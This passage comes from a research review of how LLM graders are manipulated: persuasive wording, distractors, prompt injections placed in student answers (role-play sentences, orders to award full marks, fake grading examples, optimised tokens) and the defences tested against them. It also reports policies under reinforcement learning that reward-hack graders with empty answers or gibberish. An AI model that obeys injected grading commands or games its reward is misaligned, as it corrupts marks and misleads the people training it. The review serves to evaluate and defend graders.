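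The third experiment tested two changes to the prompt, using only the MATH problems. Telling the grader to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but did not help against identity or reciprocity. Asking the grader to reason before giving its mark tended to increase the effect, because the grader included the persuasive claims in its justification. Reasoning first had also made Qwen2.5-7B accept more empty responses when it was used as an answer checker. The warning was tested on only one grader and one benchmark, so the results don't establish that warnings fail in general, but they do show that a developer should not assume a warning works.

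### The marks before any persuasion

The baseline marks in the persuasion experiment are more worrying. Without any persuasive wording, Qwen2.5-14B gave the deliberately wrong solutions an average of 3.5 marks out of 5, Qwen2.5-72B gave 3.4, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 4.1 and GPT-4o gave 3.0. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o would therefore lower the average mark by about 1.1, ten times the effect of an appeal to consistency.

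It is hard to judge how lenient these marks are. Many teachers would give 3 or 4 out of 5 to a solution with sound reasoning and one arithmetic slip, and a mistake in notation may deserve an even smaller deduction. The human reviewers checked that each solution was coherent and had a traceable answer, but they did not mark it or confirm that it contained the intended mistake, which GPT-4o may sometimes have failed to include.

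The experiment also includes no correct solutions, so it doesn't show whether the graders can tell good work from bad. A mark of 3.5 would clearly indicate a flawed solution if correct ones averaged 4.8, but if they averaged 3.8, the grader would be nearly useless with or without persuasion.

Three of the four graders gave their lowest marks on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, possibly because these problems need only a step or two, so a mistake leaves little else to reward. Graders finding mistakes more easily in problems they can solve would not easily explain the low marks, because GSM8K, which is also school arithmetic, received some of the highest.

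### Near a pass mark

A rise of 0.11 from a baseline of 3.5 is negligible for feedback on homework. It can matter when a decision is based on a threshold mark, depending on how the rise is distributed across solutions. Every solution might gain about a tenth of a mark, or one in nine might gain a full mark while the others stay the same. Hwang and colleagues report averages, which fit either pattern.

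Suppose the marks of wrong solutions follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 4. All of these figures except the mean are invented. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that would pass if persuasion raised every mark by the same amount.

| Added to every mark | Pass mark of 4 | Pass mark of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 69% |
| 0.11 (consistency) | 35% | 73% |
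| 0.27 (consistency and identity) | 41% | 78% |

With a pass mark of 4, about four more wrong solutions in every hundred pass when they include an appeal to consistency, and ten more pass with the stronger combination. This is unfair to students who don't use such wording. But most of the wrong solutions that pass would have passed anyway, so a school that found these results would do better to deal with the grader's leniency first.

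Small shifts in score can also distort comparisons between AI models. If one model habitually ends its solutions by describing how carefully it worked, and another doesn't, the first might gain 2% from that wording. This would be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores, and averaging over more problems would not remove the advantage, because it is the same on each problem.

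### Distractors in the problem

Irrelevant text can also appear in the problem, as when a textbook includes a number the student doesn't need. The tank problem might mention a second tank that holds 300 litres. The correct answer would still be 16 minutes, but a careless student might divide 300 by 15 and get 20.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, measured how much such additions mislead models that solve problems. They used word problems in Bangla and added three kinds of distractor, which in the tank problem would be the following:

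- a quantity that belongs to something else, such as the volume of the second tank
- another property of the same object, such as the tank's height
- an event with no effect, such as a plan to open a second drain that nobody carried out

GPT-4.1 and a Bangla-speaking expert checked that the answers had not changed. Accuracy fell by up to 41 percentage points in ordinary models, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-3B, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one of the two sets. It fell by 14 to 20 points in models trained to reason at length, which also wrote about five times as much text. Quantities that belonged to something else reduced accuracy the most.

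These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones appear to resist better. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write misleading hints and added them to mathematical problems. The hints reduced the accuracy of leading closed GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points. That loss is fairly small, since the hints steer the solver towards a wrong method and are therefore a harder test than a stray number.

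### Does the weakness carry over to graders?

Both studies measured solvers, so they support only indirect conclusions about graders. A correct reference answer should protect a grader well against irrelevant wording, because the grader only has to compare 20 with 16 and can ignore the second tank. The protection is weaker if the grader solves the problem anyway, as some answer checkers seem to do.

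A grader without a reference answer has to work out which quantities matter. If it is misled in the same way as the student, it will give full marks to an answer of 20 minutes and may mark down 16. Such errors would be worse than random ones because they would reward the mistake that the distractor tends to produce. The risk is greatest when a model marks solutions written by itself or by a closely related model.

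However, checking a solution may be easier than finding one. A good solution states which tank it uses, and that may be enough to correct a grader that misread the problem. But a bad solution also includes a reading of the problem. The number 300 appears in the question, and 300 ÷ 15 = 20 is correct arithmetic, so a grader that mainly looks for conflicts between the solution and the question will not find one. Graders therefore seem likely to inherit at least part of the weakness.

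Testing this directly would take little work. The grader would mark two solutions, one that ignores the second tank and one that uses it, first with the original problem and then with the distractor added. Nothing in the original problem explains the 300 litres, so the solution that uses them should be easy to reject. If the grader rejects that solution there but accepts it once the problem mentions the second tank, the distractor has misled the grader as well. Repeating the test with a reference answer would measure how much the reference protects the grader.

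A grader could also try to produce its own reference answer with a method that ignores distractors. Al Nazi and colleagues trained models to label each quantity as relevant or not, and a program then calculated the answer from the relevant ones. Adding distractors still lowered their best model's score by 12 to 14 points, leaving about a third of its answers wrong. A reference answer that is wrong this often would be worse than none for many purposes, though a stronger model would do better.

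### Written proofs

Hwang and colleagues wanted problems with a well-defined route to an answer, so they removed proof questions from the one benchmark they describe as mixing question types. Their percentages therefore may not apply to graders of olympiad or research proofs, where there are reasons to expect either larger or smaller effects.

The mark for a proof depends mainly on the argument, and irrelevant persuasion is harder to separate from an argument than from a calculation. A program could delete a sentence about the grader's past decisions, since it is plainly not mathematics. But mathematicians use the word "clearly" for steps that need no explanation, and a student can also use it to cover a gap. Inserting such words sometimes raised the score that step checkers gave a solution, even though its mathematics hadn't changed.

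A detailed marking scheme, by contrast, should reduce the influence of irrelevant wording. If the scheme gives two marks for proving a particular lemma, the grader has to look for that proof, and praise for the writer's care can't replace it. Some small influences would also be too weak to change a whole-number mark. Under Grayzel's pass mark of 6 out of 7, a one-mark increase affects the verdict only if it raises a proof from 5 to 6, which turns a fail into a pass.

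The proofs in which Ospanov and colleagues planted errors would suit an experiment. Each flawed proof could be marked in three versions: unchanged, with a neutral sentence added, and with confident wording at the site of the error. Each version could be marked with and without the marking scheme. The neutral version would provide the control that the persuasion experiment lacked.

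## Instructions to the grader placed inside a solution

A prompt injection tells the grader to raise the mark instead of giving it a reason to, as persuasive wording does. A student who has answered the tank problem with 18 minutes might add a line ordering the grader to award full marks. A human examiner would ignore the order because it comes from the student, who has no say in the marking. A language model is less reliable at separating the student's words from the teacher's.

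### Why a grader may obey the student

The model receives the marking instructions and the student's solution as one sequence of tokens. Headings can show where the solution begins and ends, but they are also tokens and don't stop the model from following a command between them. Developers train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a teacher can set up a grader just by writing a rubric. The same training makes a grader likely to follow a command in the solution.

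Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *The Compliance Paradox*, describe the problem for graders of computer programs. They define the attack surface of a submission x as S = V_LLM(x) \ V_comp(x), everything the language model reads except what the compiler uses. Comments belong to S, so a student can put a command to the grader in a comment without changing what the program does. In mathematics, the nearest equivalent of the compiler is a rule-based answer checker, because it also discards most of the text.

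Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *\*\*Important\*\* You should give me full credits!*, measured attention in one small grader, Qwen3-4B. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. An injected command received more attention than the rubric, and attention to the rubric fell slightly. This fits the idea that the two sets of instructions compete, but attention weights alone don't explain why a model gave a particular mark.

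Master keys need a different explanation, because a colon contains no command. Persuasion is closer to injection, but a false claim that an expert has checked the solution would be evidence if it were true, whereas an order to award full marks is not evidence. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ordered graders to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones, and their success rate went up. This result helps distinguish injection from persuasion, because flattery or confident wording could hardly explain why a grader would mark a right answer wrong. Among the code graders that Sahoo and colleagues tested, injections that changed the grader's role or dictated its output were also more harmful than persuasion.

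The boundary is not always sharp. A false announcement that the teacher has changed the rubric reads like information but works like a command.

### Attacks that a student could carry out

Li, Filippov and colleagues assumed that a student submits each answer once, without seeing the rubric or the grading prompt. The student must also write the added text without knowing the questions, so the same text has to work on all of them. The researchers used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing, none of them mathematical, with 100 real student answers to each. Five language models graded the answers using a rubric and a reference answer, and reasoned before giving a mark.

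The researchers tried three kinds of attack:

- Handwritten commands, which claimed to replace the rubric, the reference answer or the question, ordered full marks directly, or gave the grader the role of a lenient teacher.
- Commands written by another language model, which saw the resulting marks and revised its text over several rounds.
- A set of 32 invented grading examples, in which poor or blank answers received full marks and an approving explanation.

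An attack counted as successful if it raised the mark at all, and 56.9% of attacks succeeded on average. Handwritten commands raised every mark that Llama-3.1-8B gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the dataset. They raised between 84% and 91% of the marks from Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds of command more than 90% of the time but was vulnerable to the invented examples.

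Those examples imitate the sample gradings that teachers often put in a prompt to show a grader how strict to be. They contain no commands, so a grader that has learned only to refuse commands may still copy them. They are also much longer than a normal short answer, so a word limit would probably block most of them.

The commands revised by a language model did worse than the handwritten ones. Li, Filippov and colleagues think this is because the attacking model received only marks, with no explanation of why an attempt failed. The study had no control with harmless added text, so some small rises may be ordinary variation in marking, though the large rises from Llama-3.1-8B can't be.

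Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tried a simple injection on essays from an Estonian national trial exam. They added a one-sentence command to the end of 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 score nine criteria separately, each out of 3. The grading prompt had no protection against injection. The total rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and gains ranged from 2 to 16.

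The average gain understates how fully the grader followed the injected instruction, because good essays had little room to gain. Without the injection, GPT-4.1 gave the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of about 17.8 points. If the 100 essays were typical, the largest possible average gain was about 9.2 points, and the injection produced 70% of that. Karjus and colleagues stress that this was not a systematic analysis, and it covers only one model and one injected sentence. But every essay's score rose, so the effect is not in doubt for this setup.

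### Injections in mathematical answers

*GradingAttack* provides the most direct evidence on mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as graders on four sets of mathematical problems and one of science questions. Each grader saw the question, a reference solution and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Forty-two language models, acting as students, wrote the mathematical answers.

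The researchers compared two attacks in detail. The first was a readable sentence that told the grader to play a game in which the answer counts as correct. The second was a string of 20 tokens that a program optimised for up to 500 rounds using the grader's gradients, as in the token search on step checkers. Few students could carry out the second attack. The table gives the average success rate over the seven graders, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

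| Dataset | Role-play sentence | Optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GAOKAO23 (Chinese university entrance exam) | 44.1% (0.3–98.9%) | 16.3% (1.6–32.8%) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.7% (2.2–98.9%) | 16.2% (2.4–38.9%) |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 43.3% (0.5–98.1%) | 20.2% (2.9–50.9%) |
| Math23K (Chinese school arithmetic) | 49.0% (8.1–98.7%) | 27.5% (6.7–53.7%) |
| SciEntsBank (science) | 38.4% (3.2–99.9%) | 15.3% (4.8–25.6%) |

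Graders differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct obeyed the role-play sentence almost every time, while Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, hardly ever did. The instruction-trained version of the 7B model obeyed in 53% to 81% of cases. This is good evidence that injections exploit a grader's ability to follow instructions, though the base model may also have been worse at grading overall.

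Both attacks succeeded slightly more often on the mathematical sets than on the science questions, even though the graders had a reference solution. A reference helps only if the grader still compares the answer with it. The difference between subjects is too small to show that mathematics is more vulnerable, since real students wrote the science answers and language models wrote the mathematical ones.

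Success depended heavily on where the text appeared. In one experiment on GAOKAO23, the role-play sentence succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the whole grading prompt, but only 15% to 30% of the time next to the student's answer, the only part of the prompt a student controls. The 49% matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main experiment, which suggests that the role-play figures in the table also come from placing the sentence at the end of the prompt. They probably overstate what a student could achieve, unless the grading program puts the student's answer last.

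Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the optimised tokens are better camouflaged. Their measure of camouflage, with the settings they chose, works out as

√A ÷ (π√(x(1 − x)))

where A is the success rate and x is the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before, capped at 0.99. The score is highest when the attack changes some verdicts but leaves overall accuracy almost the same. On GSM8K it averaged 1.33 for the optimised tokens and 1.23 for the role-play sentence.

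This kind of camouflage would fool an administrator who monitors only a grader's accuracy, but a teacher who reads the answer might notice it, because optimised strings usually look like nonsense. The measure also somewhat favours weak attacks, since they change few verdicts and so have little effect on accuracy. The optimised tokens may therefore seem better hidden partly because they fail more often.

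### Newer and larger models

The most encouraging results for newer models come from *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School study by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026). They ran roughly 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The injection, placed at the beginning, middle or end, was either one sentence or a long paragraph presented as overriding all other instructions.

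Injections raised the marks given by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average. For three leading models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the average rise was about 2.6 points. Most of the larger rises among these three involved Gemini 3 Pro, whose marks for the research papers rose by more than 10 points when the long paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle, but didn't change when it came at the end. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to text at the end, so a developer can't assume that one position is safe for every model.

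GPT-4o mini differs from the other models in both age and size, so this comparison doesn't show which matters more. Gemini 3 Flash belongs to the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro, yet handwritten commands raised most of its marks in the study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, which suggests that a recent release date is not enough to make a model resist them. Schools with many answers to mark may well choose these cheaper models.

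Sahoo and colleagues argue almost the opposite about size, claiming that the most capable models are the easiest to manipulate because they are the most obedient. They call this the compliance paradox. They tested 17 attacks on nine models, using student programs in C, C++, Java and Python. Each grader gave a mark out of 100, and they counted an attack as successful if it raised the mark by more than 15 points. An earlier study of code graders, *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025), adapted more than 20 attacks and tried them on six models.

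They also calculated a severity index, which counts the points gained, triples them if the program's score rises from below the pass mark of 50 to 50 or above, and caps the result at 100. A rise from 85 to 95 scores 10, and a rise from 45 to 65 scores 60. The table gives the results for role-play, the most damaging attack.

| Grader | Success rate | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 48.4 |
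| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.0% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.4% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 29.5% | 0.6 |

These results do not support a simple rule about size. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than GPT-5 Mini, as the paradox predicts, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, was the most vulnerable, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did far better. The failure rates above 95% that the paper emphasises apply only to role-play. Averaged over all attacks, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was about 36%.

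Even the low rates at the bottom of the table may not mean that the graders obeyed the instructions. If 29.5% of GPT-5 Mini's marks rose by more than 15 points, those rises alone would add at least 4.4 to its average severity. The reported average is 0.6, so by the paper's formula its other marks must have fallen on average. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the grader is unstable.

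GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable than GPT-5, but the results are hard to compare because one study used role-play on code and the other used direct commands in essays. The difference might come from the newer model, the task or the attack. Developers have released newer models since these experiments.

### Visible and hidden text

None of these studies compares visible with hidden injections. Wanjura and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in manuscripts to obtain favourable peer reviews, but used plain text in their own experiment. A student could hide an instruction by writing it in white on a white page. If the grading program extracts the characters from the file, the model receives the same text whatever its colour, so the colour probably does not change the effect on the mark. If the program sends the model an image of the page, the model should not be able to see the white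 text either.

Hiding the text matters more for the people who check the marks. Karjus and colleagues expect a human marker would probably catch an injection, and they note that EU law requires human oversight of systems that grade important exams. But checkers can't see white text on a printed page, and they can't catch any injection if they see only the mark.

### Warnings and filters

Li, Filippov and colleagues tested two defences. The first adds a warning to the grading prompt, for example that everything between two markers comes from the student and the grader should not follow it. The second uses a separate model as a filter to detect injections before the grader sees the answer. The table gives the injections' success rates with the warnings and with PIGuard, the best filter overall.

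| Grader | Commands, with warning | Examples, with warning | Commands, with filter | Examples, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.0% | 72.8% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 56.3% | 22.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 40.1% | 0.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 84.4% | 4.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 72.7% | 7.0% | 18.2% |

The warnings changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1%, but most graders remained easy to manipulate. A warning before the student's answer reduced Qwen3-4B's attention to the handwritten injected command by about 55%, while a warning after the answer reduced it by roughly 30%. This favours putting the warning first, though the comparison measured attention, not marks.

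The PIGuard filter did much better, partly because the researchers gave each answer it flagged the mark that answer had received before the attack, as if someone had removed the injection perfectly. A real school would have to find and remove the text or mark the answer by hand.

Filters are also less effective against unfamiliar attacks. PIGuard caught 94% of the answers with handwritten commands and 78% of those with invented examples. Another filter, OSS-Guard, caught 96% and 3%, respectively.

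### Detection and false accusations

A grader that resists an injection may still not report it. Wanjura and colleagues found that the leading models mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. The long injected paragraph told the grader not to mention it, so the models may have been following that instruction in those trials. But the single-sentence injection was also mentioned in only 2.3% of trials. Wanjura and colleagues recommend that a separate model review the text when the marks are important.

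Such a review will sometimes flag honest students. PIGuard's precision was 99.6% in the test with handwritten commands, but about half of the answers in that test contained an injection, and precision would be lower where injections are rarer. The published figures imply that PIGuard flagged roughly 0.4% of honest answers. If it performed equally well at a school, it would flag about 40 of every 10,000 honest answers.

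| Answers with an injection | Injections flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,695 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 94 | 40 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 40 | 82% |

If one answer in a thousand contains an injection, about four in five flagged students have done nothing wrong. Other filters would be far worse. In the tests with handwritten commands and GPT-5 Mini as the grader, the precision and recall of OSS-20B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, imply that it flagged between 11% and 29% of honest answers, depending on the dataset. Li, Filippov and colleagues nonetheless describe its detection performance as strong.

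The harm from a false alarm depends on what the school does next. If a teacher reads the flagged answer and marks it by hand, the teacher loses a few minutes. If the system refuses to mark it or gives it zero, an honest student may have to prove that an ordinary sentence was not an attack. Even a real injection doesn't prove intent, because a student can copy hidden text from another document without noticing it.

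Mathematical solutions pose a particular difficulty because they often contain legitimate instructions to the reader. A student may write "ignore the negative root", which is part of the argument, or "please mark my second attempt", which is a reasonable request that many examiners would follow. A grader that ignores every instruction in the solution might mark the attempt that the student has withdrawn, and a filter that looks for commands might report the student for cheating. None of these studies measures how often such errors occur. Measuring this would require a set of honest solutions that contain such requests, which may be rare in ordinary student answers.

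## What happens when a model is trained against a grader

Reinforcement learning can find ways to fool a grader even when no one is looking for them. If the grader sometimes gives an empty response the same reward as a correct solution, training can make empty responses the policy model's usual answer.

### From a reward to a change in the model

Most of the runs below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy model writes several attempts at one problem, the grader scores each attempt, and the training program compares the scores within the group. The advantage of attempt i is

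Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem and all of them are wrong, but one is just the word "Solution" and the grader accepts it. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The false positive gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. If the grader had rejected all eight attempts, every reward would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from this problem, but instead it learns only to write "Solution".

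The same mistake has less influence when the policy also solves the problem in some attempts:

| Eight attempts | Mean reward | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false positive, 7 rejected | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 false positive, 3 correct, 4 rejected | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 false positive, 6 correct, 1 rejected | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| All accepted, right or wrong | 1 | 0 | – |

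False positives therefore do the most damage on problems that the policy can rarely solve. The last row matters later in training, when the grader may accept everything the policy writes. The advantages are then all zero and learning stops, even if most of the answers are wrong.

Unlike a real solution, an empty response can also work on many problems. The working for the tank problem is no use for a geometry problem, but a grader may accept "Solution" for both, so each success reinforces the same response. Training also gives the policy many chances to produce such a response. Huang and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems per training batch. If each iteration used one batch, that is about 3.7 million responses in 450 iterations. A response that the policy writes once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 37 times, even if training never made it more common.

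However, training can only reinforce what the policy writes, so it is very unlikely to find the strings of odd tokens that a gradient search produces. It can find common opening phrases for solutions much more easily, because the policy already writes them.

### Answer checkers under training

Zhao and colleagues discovered master keys in a training run where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the rewards. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Thought process:". At the same time, the KL divergence rose sharply. KL divergence measures how far a policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from.

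A rough calculation shows why a policy would end up there. Suppose it can solve half of the problems, and the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. Attempting the problems earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525. In the static tests, this grader accepted "Solution" on 88.6% of MATH problems, so writing that one word would earn about 0.89. The policy would have to solve more than 92% of the problems before real attempts earned a higher reward.

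Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on the DeepScaleR problems, again using a language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. To check whether the rewards were deserved, they had GPT-4o grade new responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

In one run, R1-Distill-Verifier, the small checker fine-tuned for the study, did the rechecking. The training reward matched GPT-4o's verdicts until about iteration 450, then surged while the reward based on those verdicts fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish, so a developer watching only for short responses would have missed part of the problem. The same divergence appeared after about 400 iterations on another mathematical dataset, Skywork-OR1, and after about 200 on general science questions.

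GPT-4o is an imperfect reference because it also accepts some master keys. But the policy's accuracy on separate benchmarks collapsed too, so the divergence was real. The table gives the best benchmark score from each run, in percent. The first two columns average six mathematical benchmarks, and the third covers a test of graduate-level science.

| Grader used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
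|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

These results come from the best checkpoints, so they don't show the later collapse. Even so, the fine-tuned checker gave worse results than rules alone on two of the three datasets, and on science the policy was no better than before training.

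An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted this. On genuine responses to DeepScaleR problems, the rules combined with R1-Distill-Verifier had 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall, while the rules combined with the original model, before fine-tuning, had 98.6% and 96.8%. Despite these similar scores, the policy trained with the original model reached 57.3% and showed no sign of reward hacking.

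The original model also accepted some fake answers in the static test, so the policy's failure to exploit it during training does not make it safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Luck may also explain the result, because they describe one run for each combination of grader and dataset, and slightly different early responses might have led the policy to a string that worked.

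The discriminative checker xVerify-3B did best. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 was still at its highest, 21.7%, at step 550. This agrees with the static test, where xVerify-3B very rarely accepted fake answers. However, this was again a single run, and it lasted only about 100 steps beyond the point where the other checker failed, so a longer run or a stronger policy might still expose a weakness.

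No policy hacked the rules when they were used alone in these experiments, but the rules' false negatives made training less effective. On DeepScaleR, the policy trained with rules alone finished 2.3 points behind the one trained with the original model rechecking the answers that the rules rejected. If a checker cannot read the form in which the policy writes an answer, eight correct attempts at a problem all get a reward of 0, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *TinyV* (2025) measures this loss by counting the problems on which all attempts get the same reward.

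Answer checkers also reward bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) reports that, in one pass through the training data for a model that handles images and text, 8.9% of about 230,000 responses had the right answer but faulty reasoning. A reward model identified these responses, so the figure is approximate.

### Step checkers and empty solutions

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, with a step checker's total score as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the checker, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With the Qwen checker, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

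The policy trained with the Qwen checker ended up giving every problem the same reply, a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The checker looks for the first error and uses the lowest step score as the total. A single sentence with no mathematics contains no error, so it gets full marks.

The same checker had resisted the gradient search, but that search could only add tokens to solutions that already contained a mistake, while the policy could leave out the solution. A test that only adds text to existing solutions cannot detect this weakness.

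The policy trained with the Skywork checker, which estimates the chance of success, instead wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong.

### How much of the reward was style

Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate style from substance in the Skywork run. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics. The average rewards were 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded solutions.

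Training therefore raised the reward by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395, and rewording removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that gain. They attribute this share, 0.169/0.395 = 43%, to style. They call the remaining 0.226 a content component because it survived the rewording.

The 43% depends on the untested assumption that rewording would not have lowered the score of a solution from the original policy. In their earlier tests, rewording lowered a larger Skywork checker's scores by 0.02 on average. If it had the same effect here, the share due to the policy's learned style would be 0.149/0.395, or 38%.

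The label "content" is a bigger problem, because if accuracy barely moved, very little of the 0.226 can have come from solving more problems. It may reflect longer solutions, more steps, or numbers that match the question more closely, all of which can remain when a solution is reworded. The share of the reward gain with no matching gain in correct answers is therefore probably much closer to 100% than to 43%.

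It is less clear that the step checkers caused the low accuracy. AIME problems are very hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers. The policy might not have improved even with a perfect grader. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes such a case, in which a far smaller model, with 135 million parameters, was rewarded for exact answers. The model solved 24 of 1,319 GSM8K problems before this training, and 21 and 16 after two separate runs. These drops are small enough to be chance, but the model clearly did not improve. The paper's hypothesis is that the model succeeded too rarely to get more than a few positive rewards.

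Larger models can learn to solve AIME problems from a reward for correct answers. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a rule-based grader alone, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 0.3% to 15.3%. But that policy was almost five times the size of the smaller one and trained on a much larger set of problems, so its improvement doesn't show what the smaller policy could have done.

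The runs show that both checkers can give high scores to worthless work and that ordinary training finds such work quickly. They don't show how much a policy would learn from these checkers on problems within its reach. One could test this by training the same small policy on GSM8K twice, rewarding correct answers in one run and using the step checker's score as the reward in the other. On problems the policy can sometimes solve, training could reward good solutions as well as empty ones.

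### Measuring the damage exactly

No perfect grader of mathematical reasoning exists, so these studies judged the damage by final answers or by another model's assessment. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying access-control policies instead of mathematics. These policies are sets of rules that allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's request to use a tool. The model being trained has to explain each decision by naming the features of the request that determined it.

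A request has ten features, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check every combination and find exactly which features are enough to settle a decision. The true reward for an explanation is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. P is precision, the share of the named features that matter, and R is recall, how fully the explanation covers a minimal set of features that settles the decision.

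The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with this exact reward and with seven kinds of degraded grader. They also computed the exact reward for every response. One degraded grader, the sufficiency grader, checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, regardless of any extra ones. Suppose three features matter and an explanation names eight, including those three. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true reward is 0.55 before penalties, but the sufficiency grader gives it full marks.

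Before training, they measured each grader's selection error on pairs of explanations with different true rewards. This is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. If a grader prefers the worse one in 10 of 100 pairs and ties in 20, its selection error is (10 + 10)/100 = 0.2. The measure suits this kind of training because the advantage depends on how the responses in a group compare, so a grader that lowers every score by the same amount does not harm training.

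The table covers five of the seven kinds. The policy's true reward before training was 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Fault | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores extra features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores extra features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
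| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |

In the first run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its answers, and the average number of features it named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The fall of 0.064 in true reward is a little over twice its standard error. The gap between this policy and those trained with the exact reward is at least 0.17, which is much too large to be chance, so most of the harm came from the policy failing to improve as they did.

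Training against the other two graders did little damage. One used an outdated version of the rules, and the other was a language model that read the explanations. Both ranked explanations nearly correctly, even though their scores were often wrong.

Selection error alone does not predict the outcome. The outcome-only grader had the highest error but did less harm than the sufficiency grader, because it soon gave every response full marks and 137 of its 150 training steps taught nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fit

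damage ≈ β × s × u

where damage is the shortfall from training with the exact reward, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the rewards differed. They found β = 1.81 for graders that score too high on average and 0.77 for those that score too low. Generosity was more than twice as costly as strictness, presumably because a policy can seek out undeserved rewards but gains nothing from undeserved rejections.

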